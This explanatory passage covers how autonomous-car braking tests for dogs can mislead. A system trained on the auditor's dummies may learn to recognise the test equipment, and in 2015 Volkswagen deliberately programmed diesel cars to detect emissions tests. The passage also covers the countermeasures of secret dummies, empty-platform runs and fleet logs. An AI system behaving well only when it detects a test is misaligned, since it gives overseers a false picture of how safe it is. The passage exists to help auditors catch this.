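A car can pass a track test without being safe for real animals. A foam dog has no body heat, doesn't move its legs like a real dog and may ride on a visible platform. If a company trains its software on the same dummies that the auditor uses, the car may learn to brake for foam dogs on platforms, even if nobody meant to cheat. A company could also cheat deliberately. In 2015 US regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognise emissions tests and pollute less during them.

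Varied tests make both problems less likely. The auditor can keep some dummies secret and change their coats, sizes, paths and backgrounds. Some runs should use an empty platform, because a car that brakes for it may be recognising the equipment. If a car avoids the published dog dummy in 58 of 60 runs but a new one in only 41 of 60, the auditor should rely on the second result.

Fleet logs provide a further check on track tests. If a car brakes for 95 per cent of dummies but only 60 per cent of real dogs at similar distances, speeds and light levels, with nobody close behind, it protects dogs less well than the track test suggested.
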